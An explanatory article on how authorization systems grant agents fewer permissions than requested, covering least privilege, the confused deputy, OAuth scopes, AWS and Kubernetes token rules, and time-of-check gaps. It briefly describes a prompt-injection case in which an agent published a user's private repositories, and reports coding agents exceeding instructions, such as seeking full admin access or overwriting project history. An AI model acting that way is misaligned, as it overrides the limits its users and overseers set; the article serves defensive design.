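# Attenuating requested permissions: why a system may grant less than an agent asks for, and why agents must check what they hold

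## Permissions, requests and the principle of least privilege

In computer security, a permission allows a program to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading a file or sending mail from an account. Programs rarely start with every permission they will need, so they request more as they run. The system may grant less than they request by allowing fewer kinds of action, access to fewer files, or less time. The rules for these requests developed in operating systems and in web services that let one company's software act inside another company's accounts. They now also apply to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses each action and carries it out by calling tools.

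When a system grants fewer permissions than a program requested, the program needs to check which ones it received. Otherwise, it will plan steps that the system then blocks, sometimes partway through a job that is hard to undo.

### Who asks and who answers

OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving outside software access to a web account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains its four roles with the example of a photo-printing service. A customer wants the service to fetch some of the pictures she keeps on a sharing site. She is the resource owner, though an owner can also be an organisation, and the printing service is the program that requests access. A server that the sharing site trusts checks who she is, obtains her approval and issues a credential to the printing service. This is the authorization server, or issuer for short. The sharing site checks the credential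 each time the printing service tries to fetch a picture. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of how such checks apply to agents, calls the component that does this the policy enforcement point, or enforcement point for short.

The issuer and the enforcement point can be on the same machine, but they act at different times. Before the work starts, the issuer decides which permissions to grant. The enforcement point then allows or blocks each action when the program attempts it.

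Without such an arrangement, the customer would have to give the printing service her password. Hardt notes that the service would then have far more access than it needs, and that she could not limit that access to some pictures or to one afternoon. She could revoke it only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other service that uses it.

### The shared folder

Suppose an agent must move 900 files out of a shared folder, /reports. It works through them one at a time, copying each file and then deleting the original, which takes five seconds per file. The agent sends the issuer a request, which lists the actions, resources and duration it wants. It asks for three verbs (kinds of action that a permission allows on a resource) for 24 hours: read, write and delete. The issuer replies with a grant, which lists the actions, resources and duration it gives. This grant contains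 read and write, for one hour.

Going from that request to that grant is an attenuation, which means the result allows no more than the original in any respect. Read access alone for a week would allow fewer operations than the agent asked for, but it would not be an attenuation of this request because it would last longer.

The agent receives a token, a piece of data it presents to show what the issuer has granted. OAuth expresses the contents of a grant as scopes, text labels that each stand for a set of permissions, so a single label might cover both reading and writing. The grant also has an expiry, after which the agent can no longer use it. Passing some of the agent's permissions to a helper program is called delegation. Attenuation matters there too, because the helper should not receive permission to delete if the agent never had it.

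The shortfall is whatever the task needs that the grant does not include. Here the agent can copy files but cannot remove the originals. It will also run out of time, because 900 files at five seconds each take 75 minutes. The surplus is whatever the grant includes that the program did not ask for, and this grant has none. The request did not fit the task well either, because the program asked for 24 hours to do 75 minutes of work.

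### Least privilege

An issuer that trims a request like this one is usually following the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a faulty program cannot erase files that it has no permission to delete. They added that the rule reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes improper uses less likely and leaves an investigator fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The military practice of telling people only what they need to know follows the same principle.

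The principle applies even to people who are trusted. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an airline whose reservation clerks can make and cancel bookings, while boarding staff can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline does not suspect the clerks of anything, but it may withhold the list from them just so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Two of the paper's other principles determine how a narrow grant works. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless specified conditions allow it. The agent in the example can't delete because no one granted it that permission, so no rule against deleting is needed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this arrangement because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets someone through and may never show up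 in normal use. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect because the authority behind it may have changed. For example, an agent that reads a file five minutes into a one-hour grant can't assume it will still have access after the hour ends.

The two authors offered all this as warnings, not absolute rules, and they recognised that changing permissions during use was a hard case. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is working on it, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, because the owner may have just realised that the file is sensitive. But cutting the person off at once may wreck the work. A permission that expires between a copy and a deletion poses the same problem on a small scale.

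In practice, systems often grant far more privilege than the principle allows. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. The first figure probably overstates the excess, since a permission can be unused most of the year and still be necessary, but the excess is very large even after a generous allowance for that.

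### Permission and authority

The word "privilege" covers two things that security researchers distinguish. Permission is what policy allows a program to do directly. Authority is what the program can bring about, including what it can get other programs to do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob its text, Bob has the authority to read it, though Bob's permissions have not changed and neither program has broken a rule.

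In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread about these two words, the computer scientist Alan Karp gave a more familiar case in reply to Nicol (2026). Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file behind a home page, but any visitor can see what it contains because the server reads the file and sends its contents. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that secrets could be kept safely in the file.

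The same can happen in the shared folder. The issuer has withheld delete permission from the agent, but suppose a clean-up program runs every night and deletes the files named in a list that the agent can write to. The agent then has the authority to delete reports without having permission to delete anything. Parkinson and colleagues define "effective authority" to cover such cases. It includes every operation an agent can cause, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. The owner cares about this authority, which does not always shrink when the issuer grants fewer permissions.

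Sometimes the issuer cannot narrow a permission far enough. In Nicol's thread, Rob Meijer gives the example of a borrowed car. Permission to borrow it gives the borrower the authority to drive someone to hospital, as the lender intends. It also gives the borrower the authority to drive the car into a canal, which the lender does not intend but has no technical means of removing.

Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether the 1975 principle calls for the least permission or the least authority, and they used two Unix commands to show that the way a program receives its resources affects how much authority it needs. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies one file to another. It gives the program two names, which are only text, so the program must open the files itself. Since a user might type any name, the program has to be able to open every file that the user can open. The command `cat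 < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat` already open. On ordinary Unix, `cat` still runs with all the user's authority, but unlike `cp`, it could do this job with access to only those two files. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

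The `cp` command relies on what Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call ambient authority: authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. To open a file, a Unix program gives the file's name and presents no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails. This is convenient, but the program gets no information about which of its permissions allowed the access. Programs also inherit far more authority than they use. Miller and Shapiro point out that a solitaire game needs a window and perhaps one file for saved games, yet it runs with all of its user's permissions and could read all of the user's email. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes the same arrangement in agents that people install on their own computers, such as OpenClaw. These agents run with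 the full privileges of whoever launches them and have no internal boundary to contain a fault in one component. Such an agent doesn't request permissions from an issuer, so there is no grant to attenuate.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of the harm this can do. It describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission, and debugging text replaced the billing records.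 The compiler was acting as a deputy for both the company and the user, with some authority from each, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. The user could therefore use the company's authority for a purpose the company had never intended.

Least privilege would have limited the damage this confused deputy could do, but it would not have fixed the confusion itself. The compiler needed to write to one file but held a licence for a whole directory. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needed protection. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy for the confusion was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both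 identifies a resource and authorises its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

### What changes when the program is an agent

Tymshare's staff could have read the compiler's code to find out which files it needed to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick the permissions it needs from a list and show them to the user at installation. An analyst can then examine the code to see whether each permission is necessary. An agent has no such code to examine, because it is given a task in ordinary language and works out its steps while it runs.

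Their example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting site, that the work is done. The least-privilege policy for this task lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. No one could have written that policy before the instruction arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent's permissions have to change, but by then its working context may contain text written by strangers. Erasing the context and starting again would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

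The difficulty is older than language models. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argued that least authority becomes knowable only when a person or a program makes a request. An ordinary program's requests, though, come from a set that its author wrote down. A script for emptying /reports will request read, write and delete access every time. An agent with the same job might find a note saying that some reports must stay, and decide to look up who wrote it, which requires access to a staff directory that nobody thought to include. Methods for estimating an agent's needs in advance exist, but they produce both overestimates and underestimates.

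Granting broad access is the easy option. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can reach. It needs only two of those tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues of one repository. They cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository caused an agent with this kind of access to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

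This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was meant to read only as data. Surapani and colleagues classify it as a variant of the confused deputy, since the agent acts on content from an untrusted source with the human user's authority. The agent is a more dangerous deputy than Tymshare's compiler because the compiler's user could supply only a file name, while the text in the repository contained a whole plan of action.

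A token that allowed only reading, and only in the one repository, would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the agent from repairing a failing build if that was the user's next task, because the repair involves writing code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends applying least privilege to agents task by task. Developers should tie permissions to the agent's current task rather than its lasting identity, adjust their scope as the task changes, and require explicit authorisation for any escalation. Under this approach, an agent cannot assume that the permissions it held for one task will carry over to the next.

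## Why a request is cut down and how the grant is worked out

An issuer may have several reasons to grant less than a program requests. Each reason limits the grant to a set of permissions, and the issuer grants only the permissions that appear in every set. This is the intersection of the sets, written with the symbol ∩.

To do this, the issuer must be able to compare permissions one by one. Parkinson and colleagues represent each permission as a pair of an operation and the resource it applies to, such as deleting one particular file. The agent in the shared-folder example asks for three operations on 900 files, so its request contains 2,700 pairs.

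### Five limits on a grant

A full version of the calculation has five terms:

grant = requested ∩ program's maximum ∩ delegator's ∩ consented ∩ policy

The requested set keeps out permissions that the program does not plan to use, but only if the program requests no more than it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone wanted read-only access to billing data and the company's coding agent sought a cloud role with full administrative control of the account.

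The program's maximum is the most it may ever hold, whoever is using it. In OAuth systems, an administrator often sets this maximum when registering the program with the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call the equivalent limit for an agent its envelope. The agent's owner sets it in advance, and the issuer cannot grant anything outside it unless the owner changes the policy.

The delegator's set contains the permissions of the person who gave the program its task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, want an agent's authority to be a constrained subset of its user's. Without this limit, people could use an agent to do things they aren't permitted to do, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler.

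The consented set contains the permissions that the resource owner agreed to grant. The photo-printing customer both delegates the job and owns the pictures, so the consented set is part of her own permissions. In a company, one person may delegate the task while another owns the folder.

Policy covers the rules in force when the request arrives. Ping Identity's *Dynamic OAuth 2.0 authorization*, part of the manual for a commercial issuer, gives an example. A program requests the scopes `openid` and `email`, but an administrator has written a policy that denies `email` to every signed-in user, so the program receives a token for `openid` only.

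The task's needs would be a natural sixth term, but an issuer can usually only estimate them. The grant's duration is also limited to the shortest period that applies.

Many systems use fewer terms. ATH Protocol, a scheme for connecting agents to online services, intersects three sets of permissions: those the service's operator approved for the agent, those the user consented to, and those the agent requested. In its example, the operator has approved reading and sending mail, the user has consented to reading, sending and deleting, and the agent has requested only reading, so the agent receives permission to read. If the agent had also asked to delete mail, it still would not have received that permission, because the operator never approved it.

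### The shared folder, term by term

Suppose that an analyst gives the agent its task and that the head of her department owns /reports. The five sets might look like this:

| Term | Permissions in the set |
|---|---|
| Requested | read, write and delete in /reports |
| Program's maximum | read, write and delete in /reports and /budgets |
| Delegator's | read and write in /reports; read, write and delete in /drafts |
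| Consented | read, write and delete in /reports |
| Policy | read, write and delete in every shared folder |
| Grant | read and write in /reports |

The delegator's term removes delete from the grant. Of the 2,700 pairs in the request, 900 are deletions, and the analyst holds none of them, so the issuer grants the other 1,800. The grant leaves out the folders /budgets and /drafts because the agent didn't request them. The head of department has already agreed to all three verbs, so asking for her consent again would change nothing. For the agent to receive delete permission, she would have to give it to the analyst, or someone who already has it would have to delegate the task.

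The example also shows why the issuer has to compare pairs of verb and folder. The analyst can delete files only in /drafts. If the issuer compared verbs and folders separately, it would find delete among her verbs and /reports among her folders, and would wrongly grant delete in /reports.

A pair is granted only if it belongs to all five sets, so the grant can't exceed any of them. Adding a sixth set could remove pairs from the grant but never add any. The issuer can check the sets in any order and get the same result.

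The order can still affect users. Ping Identity's software checks policy before it asks for consent, so it never asks users about a scope that policy has ruled out. If policy allows a scope, consent is automatic, so the user's answer no longer limits the grant separately. The manual gives the example of a company whose employment contracts already cover access to staff profiles, which makes it redundant to ask each employee again.

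An issuer must also decide what a missing term means. If it treats the missing set as containing everything, the term has no effect, and if it treats the set as empty, the program gets nothing. In the specification of User-Managed Access (UMA), an extension of OAuth for sharing resources with other people, Maler (2019) warns that a developer might set up a default policy with an empty list of requirements. A program that supplies no evidence satisfies that list, so a system that should deny by default lets everyone in.

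### Session policies on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing provider, intersects permissions this way for temporary credentials. A user or program can assume a role, an identity with its own permissions, and receive credentials that last for one session. The caller can attach a session policy, a list of permissions for that session only. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session's permissions are the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy.

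The worked example there resembles the shared folder example. A role can list the contents of a storage container named productionapp, and can get, put and delete the objects inside it. An administrator wants to give someone temporary credentials that can't delete anything. She can assume the existing role with a session policy that allows only listing, getting and putting, instead of creating a second role with fewer permissions. AWS then filters out the delete permission. Adding an action to the session policy would have no effect if the role lacks it.

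In the formula's terms, the session policy is the request and the role sets the maximum, but nothing corresponds to the delegator's permissions. AWS doesn't check the caller's own policies, because the caller temporarily gives up its original permissions in exchange for the role's. An employee who can only read could therefore gain delete permission by assuming a role that has it, provided the role's trust policy lets her assume it. Another AWS operation, GetFederationToken, does take the caller's permissions into account, by intersecting the session policy with the policy of the user whose keys made the call.

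AWS administrators can also set a permissions boundary, which limits what a user's or role's own policies can grant. A session then has only the permissions that the session policy, the user's or role's own policies, and the boundary all allow. The boundary grants nothing by itself, and the three may have no permissions in common. In an AWS example, a user named Shirley has a policy that only lets her create other users, but her boundary doesn't include that action. She can't do anything on AWS until an administrator changes the policy or the boundary.

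The same calculation can include an explicit prohibition. In the productionapp example, an administrator attaches to the container a policy that denies delete to everyone, and this overrides any policy that allows it. Subtracting the prohibited actions has the same effect as intersecting with the set of all other actions, so the order of the steps still makes no difference.

The order in which policies are applied matters when some of them add permissions. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, a permission in either the user's policy or the resource's policy is enough. Suppose a session policy allows only reading, and the resource's policy allows deletion. If the resource's policy names the role, AWS adds its permissions before the session begins, and the session policy then removes the permission to delete. If the resource's policy names the session itself, AWS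 adds the permissions afterwards, and the session can delete. In that case, an agent that read only its session policy would underestimate what it could do.

### Scope labels that do not behave like sets

OAuth requests contain scope labels instead of pairs. Hardt defines a scope as a space-separated list of case-sensitive strings. Each authorization server decides what its strings mean, and each string adds to the access the program requests. The format doesn't show when one label includes another, so an issuer that compares labels as text can get the intersection wrong.

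In a guide for developers who implement UMA, Maler and Machulak (2017) describe a service with two scopes. The `user` scope allows reading and writing, and the `admin` scope allows both of those and more. Suppose a program's maximum is `admin` and it requests `user`. The issuer should grant the request, because `admin` includes every permission in `user`. An issuer that only compared the two strings would find no match and grant nothing.

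Broad labels cause a different problem because they bundle permissions that an issuer may want to grant separately. Maler and Machulak also describe an interface for health records with only two scopes, `read` and `write`, where `write` covers creating, updating and deleting. If /reports used these labels, the issuer could not make the grant in the example. It would have to either withhold `write`, leaving the agent able only to read, or grant `write` and let the agent delete as well.

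An issuer must compare wildcard patterns by what they match. `/reports/*` and `/reports/2025/*` are different strings, but every file that matches the second also matches the first. Two patterns can also overlap when neither contains the other.

Some servers don't make the comparison. *BDA-03* (2021), a discussion among developers of health-record software, concerns a conformance test that requested `user/*.read` and expected an error. One developer, Cooper Thompson, said his server ignored that scope and issued a token with the system-level scopes the client was registered for. This replaces the request rather than attenuating it, because the new token could allow things the client never asked for.

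A more careful issuer would expand each label into pairs, intersect the pairs, and then choose labels that fit inside the result. Some platforms supply part of the information this requires. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub ranks its repository roles from least access to most, as Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin, so the intersection of two roles is the lower one. AWS sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management, but these categories aren't ranked, and permission to write an object doesn't include permission to read it. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a parameter to OAuth that carries more detail than a label can. An issuer can compare detailed requests more precisely, though it still has to know what each value covers.

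Some limits aren't sets of permissions. Chen and colleagues give the example of a research agent whose user wants it to download academic papers, but no more than 100 an hour. A scope can include or omit permission to download, but it has no standard way to express the rate.

Combinations of permissions are harder still to handle. Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel through which it can send data out or change something. If an agent requests all three, the issuer has to leave one out, but the rule doesn't determine which. The issuer will drop whichever one it considers last, so the grant depends on the order in which it considers them.

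### Refuse, narrow, hold or grant in full

When a request exceeds the limits, the issuer can refuse all of it, grant the part within the limits, hold it until someone approves it, or grant everything. The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework (Hardt) permits both refusal and narrowing. The server may ignore some or all of the requested scope, following its own policy or the owner's instructions, and the framework defines error codes for invalid scopes and denied requests.

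Developers disagree about whether an issuer should reject a request that asks for too much or grant only the permitted part. In September 2022, a developer opened issue 884, *Consider a lenient scope validation strategy in OAuth2ClientCredentialsAuthenticationProvider* (yonyes, 2022), in the public tracker of Spring Authorization Server, a Java library for building issuers. The developer reported that the library rejected a whole request if the program lacked permission for even one scope in it. The code compared each requested scope with the program's registered list and raised an error at the first one without an exact match.

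The argument for narrowing was that administrators change what a program may do, and its developers may not update its requests promptly, or ever. Under the strict rule, withdrawing one rarely used permission stops the program from doing anything. The agent in the shared folder would be unable to read any reports because it had also asked to delete them.

A maintainer of the library cited OAuth's wording and agreed to consider a more lenient rule, then suggested letting each application replace the validation step with its own. A contributor called appchemist warned that another part of the library already allowed such replacements, and that a lenient check there could lead to a token that included unpermitted scopes. Because a validation step only passes or rejects a request, a developer who relaxed it and changed nothing else would go from refusing excessive requests to granting them in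 full. appchemist proposed that the library should by default issue only scopes that were both requested and permitted. The maintainers made validation replaceable instead.

Broadleaf Commerce's *Class ScopeNarrowingOAuth2ClientCredentialsAuthenticationProvider* documents a version of the Spring code that does narrow the request. This version removes the scopes that the program isn't allowed to have and raises an error only if none are left.

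A post in the forum thread *Error when getting token using client scopes* reports that version 9 of Keycloak, an open-source issuer, ignored scopes it didn't recognise, whereas version 10 rejected the request. The post's author thought the standard allowed both behaviours. Rejecting the request has a clear advantage, since a misspelt scope name produces an error that the developer will notice.

The general argument for refusing a request is that the program can detect the problem immediately. If the issuer refuses the shared-folder request, the agent knows before it copies any files. If the issuer grants a narrower token instead, an agent that doesn't check it will find out when it tries to delete the first original. Narrower grants can also surprise developers. In *Questions about Keycloak UMA 2.0 implementation*, a mailing-list thread, testers requested read and write access for a user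 who could only read. They expected a refusal, but Keycloak returned a valid token for read access.

A refusal may not identify the scope that caused it, however. The error yonyes quoted was just `invalid_scope`, and a program that received it might have to request its scopes one at a time to find the one responsible.

Whether it is better to grant part of a request or refuse it all depends on whether that part is useful without the rest. A program that summarises email and files it in folders can still write summaries if it can't move messages. Moving a file is harder to split, because copying without deleting leaves two copies. For the shared folder, refusing is safer unless the issuer knows that the agent checks what it was granted.

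Maler's specification leaves the choice to the server because part of a request might not be useful to the program. In its example, a program tries to edit a photo album. The server that stores the album asks the issuer for permission to edit the album and view its two photos, and the program separately asks to download. The issuer therefore considers six permissions: edit and download for the album, and view and download for each photo. The album's owner allows this user only to view the first photo.

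The program had requested only permission to download, so the permission to view came from the storage server's part of the request. UMA takes the union of what the program and the server request, so a program can receive a permission it never requested. The five-term formula would rule this out.

The issuer can grant that one permission, refuse the request, or hold it and ask the owner to allow more. If the issuer holds the request, the program receives a ticket and uses it to check back later. The issuer can set a minimum wait between checks. Holding lets the owner make an exception that the rules don't cover, but the work stops until the owner answers, and an agent that runs overnight may wait until morning.

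An issuer can reasonably grant an excessive request in full only after someone with the right to raise the limit has done so. If it grants the full request without that change, it has left a term out of the calculation, as in the mistake appchemist described.

### Consent as a limit

The issuer can look up most of the terms, but consent often requires a person to decide on the spot. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday it finds a suitable park, and she gets a prompt to let it book parks and write to her calendar. The prompt doesn't mention the picnic, so she may not connect the two. She might want to know which park it chose or whether there is a fee, but she can only grant or deny the request. The owner of a home with hundreds of connected devices could also face thousands of scopes to approve.

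Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published around the feature's launch in March 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Claude Code showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

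Most of what a coding agent proposes is probably harmless, so someone who read every prompt closely might still approve nearly all of them. The percentage therefore doesn't prove that users were careless. It also covers approvals of single actions, whereas on an OAuth consent screen users approve permissions that a program may use many times.

In Anthropic's figures from August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, so they were willing to refuse when asked about a whole plan. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

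The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how inattentive people are. Anthropic also published it to support a feature that replaces these prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, and an issuer that prompts more often may get less protection from each answer.

Some users remove the limit altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. In the shared folder, the head of department approved all three verbs, and the grant excluded delete only because the analyst didn't hold that permission. If the analyst had held it, the consent step would not have stopped the agent from deleting reports.

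Even when a person has clearly agreed to something, it can be hard to tell how much they agreed to. Auto mode uses a second model to judge whether the user has authorised each risky action. In Anthropic's March tests, this model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one case, it treated a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's recorded history.

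## Shorter expiry and permissions that change during a task

An issuer limits a grant's duration much as it limits the permissions in it. Instead of intersecting sets, it compares end times and picks the earliest:

end of grant = earliest of (requested end, issuer's maximum, end of the parent permission)

The parent permission is the one the grant derives from. In the shared-folder example, it is the analyst's own access to /reports. Suppose the issuer answers the agent's request at 9:00, and the agent has asked for access until 9:00 the next day. The issuer allows at most one hour and the analyst's access lasts until 18:00, so the grant ends at 10:00. If the analyst's access ended at 9:40, the grant would end then too.

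Even if the agent had permission to delete, at five seconds a file it could move only 720 of the 900 files in the one-hour grant, and the other 180 would need another 15 minutes. The last deletion would fall in the final second of the grant, so if one earlier file took six seconds, the agent could copy the 720th file and then fail to delete the original. The hour starts when the issuer creates the token, not when the agent first uses it. An agent that spent the first five minutes listing the folder would move 60 fewer files.

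The expiry rule has to compare end times, not lengths. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents inside companies, in which a delegated permission may not have a longer lifetime than the permission it comes from. But if the analyst's access runs from 9:00 to 10:00 and she delegates it to the agent at 9:50 for an hour, the two lifetimes are equal, yet the agent's runs until 10:50. Tallam's design handles this by checking every permission in the chain when the agent acts and ignoring any that have expired. The agent's access therefore stops at 10:00, although its own record gives an end time of 10:50.

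### Shortening a duration or rejecting it

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, gives those programs tokens through an interface called TokenRequest. The program requests a duration, and the reply gives the token's expiry time. The interface's design document, *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), warns that the issuer may choose a different duration, so the program has to check the expiry in the reply.

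Administrators can set a maximum token lifetime. If a request exceeds it, the issuer returns a token that lasts for the maximum, according to the documentation of Gardener, a tool for managing Kubernetes installations. With a one-hour maximum, an agent that asked for 24 hours would get a valid token for one hour and no error. Some maximums are too high to matter. Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for the company's version of Kubernetes, gives the default maximum as 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years.

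The token can also last longer than the program asked, which isn't an attenuation of the request. The manual page for *kubectl create token*, a Kubernetes command that requests tokens, allows for both shorter and longer lifetimes.

A Kubernetes token can remain valid after the expiry given in the server's reply. Older Kubernetes tokens lasted as long as the account they belonged to, so many client libraries never reloaded them. To avoid breaking programs that use those libraries, the developers added an exception for one particular requested duration, between one and two hours. The server reports that duration to the program but accepts the token for a year, and it counts the programs that keep using old tokens. A program can safely plan its work around the reported expiry, but a thief could use a stolen token long after that, for up to a year. A configuration check published by the security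 company Tenable recommends turning off the extended lifetime for that reason.

AWS rejects a request for a session longer than the role allows. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the reference page for the call that starts a role session, a caller can request from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between one hour and 12 hours. If the caller asks for 12 hours and the maximum is six, the call fails. The shared-folder agent's request for 24 hours would fail for any role. If the caller starts the session from another role's session, the limit is one hour, and a longer request also fails.

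A call can succeed without granting every action in the caller's session policy, because AWS leaves out those that the role lacks. The session can also be shorter than the caller wanted, without an error. A caller that doesn't specify a duration gets one hour, according to AWS's *Update settings for a role*. When a company's own sign-in service authenticates the user, the session lasts for the requested duration or until the end time in the sign-in response, whichever is shorter, according to AWS's *durationSeconds*. AWS does reject a request for a duration longer than the role's maximum.

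Rejecting a request that exceeds the maximum duration makes the limit hard to overlook, but the caller has to look up the maximum or guess it. Shortening a duration does less harm than dropping a verb, at least when the work divides into small independent pieces. For example, the agent could finish moving 720 files in one hour with all three verbs, but would produce 900 duplicates in 24 hours without delete permission.

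### Renewal and revocation

A program whose work outlasts its grant needs a new grant before the old one expires. Kubernetes automates this for tokens that it delivers as files. The component that manages each machine starts trying to replace a token after 80% of its lifetime or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. For a one-hour token, that is after 48 minutes, when the agent would have moved 576 files. A second one-hour token issued then would last until 10:48, well after the job would finish at 10:15. The agent would still have to reread the token file, because the server rejects the first token once it expires.

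The issuer decides on each renewal separately and applies the rule about end times again, so renewals cannot extend the agent's access past 18:00, when the analyst's access ends. Tallam bans open-ended delegation and has long jobs run on repeated renewals, each of which leaves an audit record.

In OAuth, the issuer can supply a refresh token along with the access token that the program presents to the enforcement point. The program sends the refresh token only to the issuer, which replies with a new access token. Under Hardt's framework, the program may ask for all or part of the scope the owner originally approved, but no more. It might ask for read alone when only reading remains. It can still ask for write at the next refresh, because any replacement refresh token has the same scope as the old one. The issuer can also narrow the new access token without being asked, perhaps because the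 owner has withdrawn consent for one scope or an administrator has changed the policy. An agent could therefore start with read and write and hold only read after a refresh, so it has to examine each new token as carefully as the first.

An issuer can also end a grant early. Kubernetes can tie a token to an object such as a pod, the unit in which it runs a program, and the token stops working when someone deletes the pod. AWS lets administrators revoke a role's existing sessions. The expiry recorded in a token is therefore only an upper limit, and an agent whose token expires at 10:00 may lose its permission to delete files before then.

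Revocation may not take effect immediately. If the enforcement point checks each action's token with the issuer, a revoked token stops working at once. If it checks only the issuer's signature and the recorded expiry, it will accept a revoked token until the token expires. In such a system, a short expiry partly makes up for this delay by limiting how long a withdrawn permission can be used.

### The gap between checking and using

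Suppose the agent has delete permission and checks it immediately before each deletion. The check can still be out of date when the deletion is due:

1. At 9:30:00, the agent asks whether it may delete report 360, and the answer is yes.
2. At 9:30:01, the head of department revokes the permission.
3. At 9:30:02, the agent sends the delete command.
4. The enforcement point blocks the command, because the permission no longer exists.

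Programmers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The answer is true only for the moment when the agent asked. A second check just before the deletion would shorten the gap but not close it. However often the agent checks, the check and the deletion are still separate steps, and someone could change the permission between them.

In this sequence, the agent's plan fails but the system stays secure. The outcome is worse if the gap falls between the enforcement point's check and the deletion itself. Suppose the enforcement point approves the deletion at 9:30:00, but a slow storage server doesn't delete the file until 9:30:02, a second after the owner withdrew permission. To prevent this, the system has to treat the final check and the deletion as a single step, so that a revocation can't come between them.

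*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets a similar requirement for coding agents. If a permission ends while an approved call is on its way, the system must either put the two events in order or check the permission again immediately before the call takes effect. The recheck greatly shortens the time in which the permission can end unnoticed, but eliminates it only if nothing can change between the check and the effect. The paper's experiments handled one request at a time, so they didn't test simultaneous calls and revocations.

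### Permissions that change while an agent works

A fixed expiry does not depend on what the agent is doing. Three designs from 2026 change an agent's permissions in response to its progress or behaviour.

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and grants and revokes permissions according to a written contract for the task. In one example, the agent must carry a timeout setting from one source file into another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues handles, which are references that work only for the files in that grant and only until the grant ends. PORTICO runs the tests itself and ignores any message from the model that the task is finished. Once the tests pass, it removes the handles from the agent's tools and rejects any attempt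 to reuse them.

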